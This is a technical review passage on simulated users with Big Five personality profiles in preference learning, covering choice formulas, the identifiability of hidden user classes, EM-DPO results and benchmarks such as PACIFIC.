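Weighting these probabilities by the class shares gives 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 0.35. An analyst who sees only the pooled choices would conclude that people mildly prefer helping others, although every simulated user has a strong preference one way or the other. P2 and P3 users also behave identically on this pair for different reasons. P2 users dislike wildness and don't care about helping, while P3 users like helping and don't care about wildness.

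With three options, the probability of choosing a phrase is *e* to the power of its reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all three. The third phrase added here, "Have difficulty imagining things", scores −1 on openness, so its rewards are −3, 3 and 0 for P1, P2 and P3 users. P1 users then choose "Act wild and crazy" 88 per cent of the time, P2 users choose the new phrase 95 per cent of the time, and P3 users choose "Love to help others" 79 per cent of the time. Across the population, the three phrases get 31, 33 and 36 per cent of the choices, so users as a whole look almost indifferent.

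### What the construction fixes in advance

The formula for simulated users uses only a phrase's label, not its topic or wording. The 990 phrases therefore reduce to ten kinds, one for each combination of trait and sign, plus a neutral kind if any phrases score 0 on their own trait. Phrases of the same kind are tied for every simulated user. For example, "Act wild and crazy" and "Feel comfortable around people" both score +1 on extraversion, so a P1 user chooses between them with equal probability, although plenty of sociable people would accept the second description of themselves and be embarrassed by the first.

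Each phrase also counts towards only one trait, at full strength. In real questionnaire data, statements differ in how strongly they correlate with a trait, and many correlate with two. According to ORI (2008), a technical report from the Oregon Research Institute, the IPIP's writers designed most of the first 858 items to measure facets of the Abridged Big Five-dimensional Circumplex, a model in which most facets blend two traits. The report's example of an IPIP item, "Act wild and crazy", plausibly indicates low conscientiousness as well as extraversion. If it also had a score of −1 on conscientiousness, P3 users would choose it over "Love to help others" 2 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent.

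Under the formula, a 0 in a class vector means complete indifference to a trait, rather than an average level of it. P1 and P2 users, who make up 60 per cent of the population, have a 0 for agreeableness. They would pick "Insult people", an IPIP-NEO-120 item that lowers the agreeableness score, over "Love to help others" half of the time, and the population as a whole would pick it 31 per cent of the time. Real people of average agreeableness don't behave like this. In the human data that Jiang and colleagues used, the average agreeableness score was 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the typical respondent leans towards the kind statements and away from the unkind ones. A more realistic formula would add a term for each phrase's general appeal, shared by all classes.

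All members of a class have the same personality vector, so two P1 users shown the same pair can make different choices only by chance. This removes the continuous variation that the Big Five scales were built to measure, though that variation would be hard to detect anyway in an experiment with one comparison per user.

The size of the numbers also matters, because it determines how decisive users are. Doubling the P1 vector would make P1 users choose "Act wild and crazy" in the example above 98 per cent of the time instead of 88. The questionnaires don't set this scale, because a trait score measures how a person compares with others. Turning it into a reward requires an assumption about how consistently people act on their traits. Chidambaram and colleagues chose 3, 2 and 2.5 as convenient values for an experiment, and didn't estimate them from people's answers.

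Together, the ties and the noise limit how well any method can predict these users' choices. Suppose the ten kinds of phrase are equally common and the program draws two at random. For a P3 user, the rewards are then equal in 44 per cent of pairs, differ by 2 in 48 per cent and differ by 4 in 8 per cent. Somebody who knew the user's vector exactly would guess right 50, 88 and 98 per cent of the time in these three cases, or 72 per cent overall. P1 and P2 users face fewer ties, and the same calculation gives 81 per cent for them. An algorithm that predicts 70 per cent of P3 users' choices is therefore close to the maximum.

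### A doubtful label

Errors in the phrase labels carry over to the simulated users, and one of the two examples that Chidambaram and colleagues give looks wrong. They say that "readily overcome setbacks" scores −1 on conscientiousness, which would mean that people who recover well from setbacks are less conscientious.

The IPIP's scoring of similar statements suggests neuroticism instead. On the IPIP-NEO-120, agreeing with "Remain calm under pressure" lowers the neuroticism score. The 60-item version in *The IPIP-NEO-60*, by Maples, Williamson and colleagues, measures vulnerability with two reverse-scored items about staying calm. Vulnerability is the facet of neuroticism that concerns coping badly with stress. Readily overcoming setbacks is close to its opposite, so the natural label is −1 on neuroticism.

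The minus for "readily overcome setbacks" is hard to justify, even if composure is linked to conscientiousness. That link is defensible, since the IPIP also uses "Remain calm under pressure" in a scale called deliberateness, alongside "Choose my words with care", and deliberateness is close to conscientiousness. But the statement counts positively in that scale, so a link of this kind would give "readily overcome setbacks" a plus. The mistake may be only in the paper's description, with the correct label in the data.

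If the mistake is in the data, it changes what each class wants:

| "Readily overcome setbacks" | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward if −1 on conscientiousness | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Reward if −1 on neuroticism | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Chosen over "Love to help others", first label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Chosen over "Love to help others", second label | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The pooled rate rises only from 31 to 35 per cent, so nobody would notice the error from the population's choices. But the error is large within the classes. Calm P1 users become indifferent to a phrase that describes them well, and P3 users, who have no view on neuroticism, come to dislike the phrase.

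How much a mislabelled phrase matters depends on what the simulated users are for. In a test of an algorithm, the labels define the right answer, so a wrong label doesn't invalidate the grading, but it does make the task harder in an unintended way. A language model trained on P1 users' choices can learn that they favour phrases about staying calm and apply this to phrases it has not seen, because it has learned something about what the words mean. A mislabelled phrase breaks that pattern, and the model can only memorise it as an exception. One such phrase in 990 would be negligible, but a few dozen could make a good algorithm look worse than it is. If the users are meant to stand in for people, each wrong label is a false claim about what people with that profile choose.

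### Users written as prompts

The other common method is to describe the traits in a prompt and have a language model play that user throughout a conversation. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) does this to test customer-service agents at the payments company PayPal. Each simulated user has five trait scores between 0 and 1, and the program turns each score into one of five descriptions. An agreeableness score below 0.2 becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging", and one above 0.8 becomes "highly accommodating, conflict-averse". Researchers can add other traits, such as patience or familiarity with technology, and can draw hundreds of users at random from a distribution they choose.

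In one experiment, four such users brought the same five tasks to a support agent. The user with high extraversion and neuroticism ("Impatient") paid a pending bill in 3 steps. The user with high neuroticism and low extraversion ("Anxious") kept asking for clarification until the conversation reached its 15-step limit. A formula over labelled phrases can't produce conversations like these because it can't write messages.

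Agarwal and colleagues' experiment provides too little evidence for their conclusion that personality predicts failure. Language models acting as judges marked 2 of 19 conversations as failures. Both were requests for a list of recent transactions, one from the Impatient user and one from an Aggressive user. Only one conversation was judged for each combination of user and task. When Agarwal and colleagues reran the combinations 16 times each, checking only whether the agent completed the task, the Impatient user got the transactions every time and the Aggressive user got them 14 times. The agent succeeded 15 times with the Analytical user, whom the judges had passed. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

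The language model also played some personalities less accurately than others. Judges rated how well the messages fitted each user's description, and their ratings averaged 0.88 over the Analytical user's five conversations and 0.72 over the Aggressive user's. Developers train these models to be polite, which probably explains the Aggressive user's lower rating.

*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) simulates users who go through a sequence of everyday events and ask an assistant for help. It describes their traits with adjectives rather than scores and combines them with demographic facts and lasting preferences. One simulated user is a patient, emotionally stable, confident and curious young man who lives in a city, wants structured and detailed communication, and dislikes confrontation. Before each message, the program checks whether the assistant is repeating itself, infers the user's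 mood and decides whether the user would continue.

The prompt states that the man likes structured and detailed replies, so his conversations can't show what his personality alone would imply about his tastes. Stating preferences makes sense for a benchmark of personalised assistants, which needs users with definite wishes, but it means that LifeSim doesn't test the link between traits and preferences.

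Judges rated the LifeSim users as highly consistent with their profiles. Language models gave them between 94 and 97 points out of 100, depending on which model played the user, and human raters gave them between 93 and 95 on a smaller sample. The events that the program invents for the users scored 97 for fitting the profile. Yet one of the published examples pairs the profile of an anxious, withdrawn young woman with the life of a middle-aged married man, who sprains an ankle at the zoo and asks for help cheering up his fitness group, even though the profile specifies a low motivation to support others. This could be an error in preparing the table, but raters checking for consistency should catch this kind of mismatch.

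A prompt also gives less precise control over traits than the list of scores suggests. Jiang and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5 more extraverted by giving it a description of an outgoing person, then measured the result with the MPI. Its extraversion score rose from 4.00 to 4.58 on the five-point scale, but its conscientiousness also rose, from 3.83 to 4.54, and its neuroticism fell from 3.12 to 1.58. Outgoing people tend to worry a little less than others, but the drop in neuroticism was more than twice as large as the intended rise in extraversion. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may follow such descriptions more exactly. With a formula, a researcher can change one number in a class vector without changing the other four.

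The formula lets a researcher control the reward function, the amount of noise and the size of each class, but the simulated users can judge only phrases that already have trait scores. A P1 user, for example, has no preference between two explanations of a tax form until somebody scores each explanation for openness, extraversion and neuroticism. In either case, we don't know whether real people with that profile would agree.

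A simulated user defined by a prompt can react to any text, but the researcher controls only the description. The language model determines how strongly each trait matters, what an anxious person wants from an explanation of a tax form, and everything else the description leaves out. All of this can change when the developer updates the model. A researcher could estimate the reward function the model acts on by collecting thousands of choices from the same simulated user. That function would still describe only how the model portrays such a person, and how closely the portrayal matches real people would need to be tested separately.

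Prompted users don't automatically supply preference pairs, either. AgentWorld can export pairs for DPO training, but it forms them from responses that its judges scored high and low on qualities such as coherence and relevance. The simulated user never chooses between the responses. Training on those pairs would teach a model the judges' preferences, even though each conversation is labelled with a user's Big Five scores.

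## Recovering hidden personality classes from choices

A developer who trains on real preference data doesn't know which class each user belongs to, or whether there are any classes. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore hid the labels P1, P2 and P3 from their algorithm. An algorithm can find the classes from choices alone only if they are identifiable, meaning that enough data of this kind would determine them uniquely. If two different populations would produce exactly the same data, no algorithm can tell them apart, however many users the data covers.

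### One two-way choice per user

Chidambaram and colleagues give a short proof that one two-way choice per user is not enough. Suppose half of a population has the reward vector *v* and the other half has −*v*. Let *d* be the difference in reward between two options for the first half, so that the difference for the second half is −*d*. The share of the population that chooses the first option is then

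$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-d) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac12\,\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big) = \tfrac12$$

This holds for every pair of options, so equal numbers of P1 and P2 users would produce the same data as a population of indifferent people choosing at random. Doubling the strength of both classes' preferences would not change the data.

The simulated population also contains 40 per cent P3 users, which makes the ambiguity stranger. P1 and P2 users still cancel out, so the share choosing the first option depends only on *d*₃, the difference in reward for P3 users:

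$$0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(d_3) = 0.7\,\sigma(d_3) + 0.3\,\sigma(-d_3)$$

The right-hand side describes a population with no P1 or P2 users, in which 70 per cent are P3 users and 30 per cent are their exact opposites. Even with unlimited pairs, an analyst could conclude that people differ only in whether they like order and kindness, and miss openness, extraversion and neuroticism. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes the general point that pairwise data encode how likely each option is to win each comparison, and Bradley–Terry training finds the closest approximation to those probabilities that a single reward function allows.

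The cancellation only happens between users who are exact opposites, so pairwise comparisons can sometimes still reveal the classes. According to *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), if there are exactly two classes, comparisons among five or more items determine both of them except for special combinations of scores, including those of mirror-image classes. But developers rarely know how many classes there are, and if tastes vary continuously on both sides of indifference, many users will have a near-opposite in the population.

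### What a third option adds

As a remedy, Chidambaram and colleagues propose letting each user choose among three options. Suppose the options are "Act wild and crazy", "Love to help others" and "Avoid crowds", which scores −1 on extraversion. Their rewards are 2, 0 and −2 for P1 users and −2, 0 and 2 for P2 users.

| Share choosing | P1 | P2 | Half P1, half P2 | Indifferent users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
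| "Act wild and crazy" | 87% | 2% | 44% | 33% |
| "Love to help others" | 12% | 12% | 12% | 33% |
| "Avoid crowds" | 2% | 87% | 44% | 33% |

The mixed population would still split evenly between any two of these phrases. When all three are offered, users choose the middle one less often because it is nobody's favourite, which distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. Offering three options also resolves the other ambiguity. In the true population of P1, P2 and P3 users, 39 per cent would choose "Love to help others" from this set, compared with 57 per cent in a population made up of 70 per cent P3 users and 30 per cent their opposites.

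Three-way choices work because liking an option raises its share more than disliking lowers it. In a two-way choice, a 2-point preference for or against an option moves its share from 50 per cent to 88 or 12, so the gain and loss are equal. With two neutral alternatives, the same preference moves its share from 33 per cent to 79 or 6, so the gain is larger. A divided population therefore chooses the option more often than an indifferent one does, and the size of the excess shows how divided people are.

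The general theorem comes from economics, where researchers use the same formula to model what consumers buy. As Fox, Kim and colleagues showed in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (2011), choices determine the whole distribution of preferences in a population, even with one choice per person and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Rewards must be a weighted sum of features that the analyst knows, with weights that differ between people. In the version that Chidambaram and colleagues use, there are four further conditions:

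- Extreme weights are rare enough that the averages of their higher powers don't grow too fast. Normal distributions pass.
- The features of each option vary continuously and in every direction around zero. A small range is enough.
- The options a person sees have nothing to do with that person's preferences.
- There are at least three options.

The proof is easiest to follow in the working-paper version by Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), also called *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*. It examines how the share of people choosing an option changes as one of the option's features rises slightly above zero. If this share is plotted against the feature, the slope of the curve at zero gives the average weight people put on the feature, and the curvature gives the average squared weight, which measures how much people differ. Higher derivatives give averages of higher powers,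 and under the first condition these averages determine the distribution. With two options, the curvature at zero is always zero because the logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so it gives no information about the spread of preferences. With three options, the curve bends at zero, and its curvature does provide that information.

The phrases in the personality experiment fail the second condition because their trait scores can only be −1, 0 or +1. Bajari and colleagues remark that nobody had yet studied features of this kind. If there are ten kinds of phrase, all the possible three-way choices yield at most 330 independent frequencies, which is too few to determine an arbitrary distribution of preferences, since it can take infinitely many shapes. That may well be enough for three classes, which take only 17 numbers to describe (five weights each and two class shares), but having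 more frequencies than unknowns doesn't prove that the classes can be recovered. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the trait scores, whereas the language model sees only the text of the phrases and has to work out what they have in common. So the theorem makes it plausible that three options would help in this experiment but doesn't guarantee it.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not establish how much data is enough. Bajari and colleagues warn that small errors in the observed frequencies might produce large errors in the estimated distribution.

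A different line of theory seems to contradict the claim that three options suffice. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates a result from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) that rankings of *m* options can't always identify *k* classes if *m* is 2*k* − 1 or less. Two classes therefore require at least four options, and three classes at least six. In *MoPLEx*'s example, half of the users in one population rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. A second population is split equally between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of only three responses at a time give identical data for both populations. The populations differ only in whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no set of three responses contains both pairs.

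The two results rest on different assumptions. In Li and colleagues' setting, each class can score each response in any way, so learning how someone feels about A and B implies nothing about C and D. In Fox and colleagues' setting, all four responses share a few known features, so a weight learned from one set of options also applies to the others. Real preferences between texts probably fall between these two cases. People who like one terse reply tend to like others, but nobody has a complete list of the features that matter.

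Li and colleagues also trained a small language model on synthetic rankings. When each ranking had only two items, the model did no better than guessing at assigning rankings to three or four classes, but it recovered the classes from longer rankings. Since annotators seldom rank six responses, MoPLEx lengthens the rankings by having a model write extra responses and placing them at the bottom. In a check on existing data, a ranking model scored over 81 per cent of such responses below the original ones. Adding these responses improved the results, but it assumes that people would have ranked them last, which will be wrong for users who like the model's own style.

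### Several choices from one person

The ambiguity also disappears if each user makes many two-way choices. A P1 user who picks "Act wild and crazy" over "Love to help others" 88 per cent of the time must have a reward difference of log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, between the two. Each pair gives one such equation, and Chidambaram and colleagues point out that enough sufficiently different pairs determine the user's whole vector. Five pairs would be enough for five traits, but a realistic reward function for text has far more parameters and would need correspondingly more pairs. The equations also require the user's choice probabilities, which one can only estimate by asking similar questions repeatedly.

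Fewer repeats are enough if a developer only wants to rank several models by the average reward they give users. Even then, Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that one comparison per user can produce the wrong ranking, even with infinitely many users. The number of times each user must repeat a comparison grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward between two models, so halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Existing data fall short of even this requirement. An early release from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and most of those were presumably on different questions.

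Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three reasons why people might split evenly over two responses. Everyone may be unsure, people may have firm but opposite views, or many may have no preference and pick something because the form requires it. Anonymous two-way choices reveal only the average direction, so all three look the same. Asking the same person twice separates firm disagreement from noise. If half of the users are P1 and half are P2, two different people choosing between "Act wild and crazy" and "Love to help others" disagree 50 per cent of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 21 per cent of the time. For indifferent users, both figures are 50 per cent. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their views look firmer than they are.

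To detect people without a preference, the form has to let them say so. For the simulated personalities, a "no preference" button would remove the noise that arises because P3 users face so many ties and have to choose at random.

Shirali and colleagues use two choices per person to correct DPO. They prove that a developer can't tell from anonymous pairs which response has the highest average reward across user types. With a second choice from each person, the developer can estimate how much reward differences vary between people and adjust the training formula. In a small simulation with three user types, standard DPO favored a compromise response, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward. The correction improves a single shared model but doesn't identify the user types.

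### How EM-DPO works

EM-DPO, the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues, looks for the classes and trains a language model for each of them at the same time. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard method for estimating two unknowns when each would be easy to estimate given the other. Here the unknowns are the users' classes and the models. The method starts with a rough guess, then alternates between guessing each user's class from the current models and training the models based on those guesses.

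1. **Make copies.** The developer makes *K* copies of the starting model, one per class, and assumes that all classes are equally large. Identical copies would stay identical, so a simple clustering of the users supplies different starting points.
2. **Estimate each user's class.** For user *i*, the program calculates how probable each copy *k* makes the choices that the user actually made. It multiplies this by the estimated share of the class, η, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

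$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice}_{ij})}$$

3. **Train with weights.** Each copy goes through DPO on everyone's choices, with each user's choices weighted by the probability that the user belongs to that copy's class. The new share of each class is the average of its probabilities over all users.
4. **Repeat.** Better models give better class probabilities, which in turn give better training weights. The experiments used five rounds with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model.

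Suppose the copies already matched the three personalities perfectly, and a user picked "Act wild and crazy" from the three phrases in the table above. P1 users pick it 87 per cent of the time, P2 users 2 per cent and P3 users 11 per cent. Multiplying these rates by the class shares of 30, 30 and 40 per cent and rescaling gives an 85 per cent probability that the user is P1, 14 per cent for P3 and under 2 per cent for P2. The choice would count heavily in training the first copy and slightly in training the third.

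With three options, *P* is the multi-option version of the choice formula, applied to the rewards that each copy's probabilities imply, so EM-DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its starting point and may settle on a poor solution. Shirali and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version, object that it has no guarantees.

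### Results on the personality data

Chidambaram and colleagues compared EM-DPO with three alternatives. Plain DPO trains one model on everybody's choices. Cluster DPO first sorts users into two groups by the text of the phrases they chose, then trains a model for each group. True-label DPO uses each user's actual class and plenty of data, so it shows what perfect sorting would achieve. Accuracy is the share of choices a model predicts correctly, and the reward margin is the average amount by which it scores the chosen phrase above the rejected one.

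| Method | Accuracy P1 | P2 | P3 | Margin P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True-label DPO | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 | 0.977 | 1.226 | 0.696 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 | 0.152 | 0.423 | 0.729 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.585 |
| Cluster DPO, three options | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 | 0.246 | 0.257 | 0.688 |
| Cluster DPO, two options | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.546 |
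| Plain DPO | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.228 |

These accuracies look low partly because ties and random choices limit even a perfect predictor to roughly 81 per cent for P1 and P2 and 72 per cent for P3. True-label DPO comes close to these limits and practically reaches the one for P3. EM-DPO with three options gets only about a quarter of the way from guessing to the limit on P1 and P2, so it has found some of the hidden structure but still misses most of it.

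Among the methods that aren't given the labels, plain DPO is the most accurate on P3, at 0.666, because the opposite choices of P1 and P2 users cancel out in the pooled data, leaving P3's preferences as the only consistent signal. When P3 users prefer a phrase by 2 points, 65 per cent of all users choose it, and when they prefer it by 4 points, 69 per cent do. A single model therefore learns a weaker version of P3's preferences. This hardly affects accuracy, which depends only on which phrase scores higher, but it reduces the margin to 0.228, less than a third of EM-DPO's. EM-DPO also has to divide the data between its copies, so the copy that serves P3 users learns from fewer relevant choices.

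EM-DPO with three options is the most accurate unlabelled method for P1 and P2, but it comes third on P3, and Cluster DPO has a larger margin on P1. Chidambaram and colleagues' conclusion that it performs best on both measures is therefore too generous. Weighted by class size, average accuracy is 58 per cent for both plain DPO and EM-DPO with two options, 60 per cent for EM-DPO with three options, and 74 per cent for true-label DPO. Inferring the classes from three-option choices therefore improved on plain DPO by about two points, compared with 16 when the classes were known.

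EM-DPO with two options is close to guessing on P1, as the theory predicts, and a third option raises its accuracy there by seven points. This is suggestive, but a three-way choice also provides more information than a two-way choice, since the user rejects two phrases instead of one. Cluster DPO, which doesn't rely on the identification theorem, gained about one and a half points from the third option, so part of EM-DPO's improvement probably comes from the extra information. Giving the two-option version more users to compensate would separate the effects.

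Some of these differences may also be noise. The published settings list 256 evaluation examples. If that is the number per class, each accuracy has a standard error of about three points. The results have no error bars. The scoring also favours methods with more models, because each class is matched with whichever model in the set suits it best. EM-DPO had four models, Cluster DPO two and plain DPO one.

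The four copies also mean that EM-DPO didn't recover the number of classes, which was three. Chidambaram and colleagues chose *K* = 4 because margins on validation data, drawn separately from each true class, peaked there or barely rose beyond it. To do the same, a developer with real users would need a small group of people who had answered many questions and happened to cover all the classes.

### One model for everyone

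A new user has no class label, so a developer may want a single model that is acceptable to every class. Chidambaram and colleagues build one by min-max regret aggregation. A class's regret is the reward it loses by using the shared model instead of the one trained for it, and the method aims to minimize the largest regret. The practical version of the algorithm trains the shared model on the weighted data for a while, measures each class's regret, gives more weight to the classes with high regret, and repeats.

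On the personality data, the worst regret was 3.44 for this method, which is 17 per cent lower than for plain DPO (4.14) and 45 per cent lower than for picking one of the four specialised models at random (6.26). These regrets are calculated for the four classes that EM-DPO inferred, using the rewards implied by its own models, so they don't measure how well the shared model serves the three personalities that generated the data.

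Whether to protect the worst-off class is partly a question of values. Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average reward, because a rule such as "maximise the lowest reward" has no definite answer. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one class's rewards fits the same choices but can change which class is worst off. A rule based on regret avoids this problem because regret is a difference in reward, so the constant cancels. Such a rule still requires comparing the size of one class's loss with another's.

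A developer who accepts the average as the goal may not need to find classes. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that ordinary reward training gives too little weight to people with firm preferences. A user's influence is proportional to the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over pairs, where *p* is the user's probability of choosing one of the two options. Someone who chooses 88 to 12 therefore counts less than half as much as someone who chooses 50 to 50. The paper's method instead learns only which option in each pair the majority prefers. If users' tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average reward. In a test with language models imitating real people, this method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. Among the three simulated personalities, P1 and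 P2 also cancel in the average, so a model that followed the average perfectly would give everyone what P3 users like.

### Countries instead of personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues ran the same methods on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from many countries. The hidden groups were Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent of users respectively. Each of 1,500 simulated users answered 32 questions, choosing each answer as often as people in the user's country did. For example, a Mexican user had an 84 per cent probability of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers.

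| Accuracy | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True-label DPO | 0.703 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| EM-DPO | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Cluster DPO | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.765 |
| Plain DPO | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.754 |

The three methods predict choices almost equally well. Weighted by group size, plain DPO is right 73.9 per cent of the time, EM-DPO 74.2 and true-label DPO 74.8. Even knowing everyone's country adds less than a percentage point, presumably because the four countries give similar answers to most of the questions. How much a method gains from finding groups depends mainly on how different the groups are. In the personality experiment, the researchers chose classes that were much further apart than the countries, including two that were exact opposites.

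The shared model did better here. Its worst regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for plain DPO and 3.54 for random picking. Its regret was zero for every group except Mexico.

EM-DPO's margins were larger than those of true-label DPO in all four countries (1.617 against 1.183 for Pakistan, for example). Its accuracy was no better, so the larger margins probably mean that the models became more confident. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found further structure within countries, but the simulated data has no such structure, because all users from one country draw their answers independently from the same percentages.

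Both experiments can show whether a method recovers groups that researchers have planted in the data, and EM-DPO with three options does so to some extent. They can't show that real users fall into such groups, since a clustering method returns however many groups the researchers specify. If Cluster DPO were run on users with no preferences, it would still put those who happened to pick phrases about parties in one group and those who happened to pick phrases about tidiness in another, and train two models that favor different phrases. Only new choices by the same users would reveal the mistake, because neither model would predict them better than chance.

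## Datasets that derive preferences from traits or questionnaire answers

The simulated users in these experiments chose between phrases such as "Act wild and crazy", which are not requests people make to an assistant. Three other datasets have more realistic requests or real users. PACIFIC contains everyday questions from users who each have one strong trait. VIBE-Bench contains distressed users who need advice that suits their personality. PAPI contains no requests, but its users are real people who filled in an IPIP questionnaire.

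### PACIFIC: everyday questions with a trait behind each answer

Assistants that remember past conversations often search them by topic, which can lead to poor recommendations. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who likes new experiences, finds parties draining, avoids small talk with strangers and once mentioned a rooftop mixer. When this user asks what to do on Saturday, a search by topic finds the mixer, and the assistant recommends it. A friend who had heard the same remarks would suggest something new to do alone or with a few close friends. Zhao and colleagues hoped that Big Five traits could give a model a similar overall impression of the user.

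To test this, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,200 items, 120 for each of ten trait directions (high or low on each of the five traits). Each item has a preference, a question and four answers, only one of which respects the preference. In one high-extraversion item, the user only enjoys concerts from the standing area close to the stage, and asks how to get tickets for a city music festival. The right answer is a pass for the pit at the front. The wrong answers are a reserved seat in the grandstand, a cheap seat in the uncrowded upper levels and a package with a quiet private lounge.

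The trait labels on MPI phrases don't specify what a person with a given trait would want, so Zhao and colleagues use two rules to infer it. For openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, they assume that people seek what mirrors their traits, as self-congruity theory in consumer research holds. A conscientious person wants a highly structured tool, and an open person wants something novel and complex. For neuroticism they assume the reverse, because anxious people don't seek anxiety. A traveller high in neuroticism prefers a three-hour layover for peace of mind, while one low in neuroticism takes the 45-minute layover and risks having to run. A language model then scores every preference and every answer from 1 to 7 on each trait and adds a confidence rating.

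The exception for neuroticism is sensible, but it isn't obvious why it should be the only one. A disorganised person may want a structured tool because they are disorganised, yet the mirroring rule gives them an unstructured one. Changing the rule for a trait would reverse which answers count as correct for everyone defined by that trait.

Zhao and colleagues asked for questions to which a safe, generic answer would probably violate the preference, so that a model can't succeed just by being generally helpful. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, kept an item only if the right answer fitted the preference, the other three answers did not, and the preference fitted its trait. For a stricter subset of 803 preferences, the right answer also had to show the same trait direction as the preference with a confidence of at least 0.7, and no wrong answer could do so.

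### Results with and without a matching history

In the main experiment, the model is given five of the user's preferences from other items, but not the one that settles the question, and must infer what the user would want. In the same-trait condition, all five share the trait direction of the right answer. In the mixed condition, they come from different traits. The noisy condition includes five matching preferences and two others. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding the correct trait labels to the preferences, and finally removed all the text and showed only labels and scores.

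They ran the same conditions on PrefEval, an earlier benchmark of 1,000 synthetic preferences that another team wrote without personality in mind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%.

| What the model sees | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | PrefEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No history | 25.75 | 33.75 | 50.5 | 38 | 46.25 |
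| Mixed-trait history | 29.25 | 29.5 | 63.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 |
| Same-trait history | 63 | 88.75 | 97.5 | 99.25 | 82.5 |
| Same-trait history plus noise | 61.75 | – | 95 | 98 | 72.92 |
| Same-trait history with labels | 76 | 89 | 99 | 99.25 | 82.5 |
| Labels and scores only | 37.75 | 8.75 | 97.25 | 97.75 | 48.33 |

(The table omits Llama's result with noise because the published figures repeat Gemma's exactly for all ten trait directions, which is probably a copying error.)

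Same-trait histories greatly help every model. Noise makes little difference on PACIFIC. Gemma's drop from 63% to 61.75% could easily be chance, because with 400 questions each percentage has a standard error of about two and a half points. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on three separate portions of the data, however, the drop averaged about five points.

Without any user history, GPT-4o-mini answered half of the questions correctly, so a better model must be able to work out many of the answers from the wording alone. This weakens Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that all four answers are equally attractive to someone who doesn't know the user, which they base on Gemma's score of about 25 per cent in the same condition.

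GPT-4o-mini and Gemini also gained a lot from mixed histories. One likely reason is that a single preference can reveal several traits. The model that labelled the concert preference rated it 7 for extraversion, but also 6 for openness and 1 for neuroticism, so the preference contains information about users whom the dataset treats as unrelated to it.

Gemini's accuracy was 61.5 per cent with five mixed preferences and 59.5 per cent with 25. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more raw history doesn't help and that a model needs personality as a compressed form of it. But the difference is within the margin of error, and the histories are unrealistic. If 25 preferences come evenly from all ten directions, they will include contradictions such as both loving and hating crowds. A real person's preferences would conflict less, so a longer history should be more useful.

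In the last row of the table, the model receives only the user's trait direction and four sets of trait scores, one for each answer, without the question, the answers or anything the user has said. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini still get more than 97 per cent right, because the right answer is nearly always the one whose scores match the user's trait. A few lines of code could presumably make the same comparison. The smaller models fail at it, but it doesn't involve anything about human preferences.

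### The comparison with PrefEval

PrefEval's preferences were not written from traits, so it offers a fairer test of whether personality connects preferences in different areas of life. Zhao and colleagues had a language model add trait scores, leaving the text and correct answers unchanged. Only 613 of the 1,000 preferences reflected some trait with a confidence of 0.7 or more. The published results by trait omit four of the ten trait directions (high extraversion, and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism) because they had so few examples.

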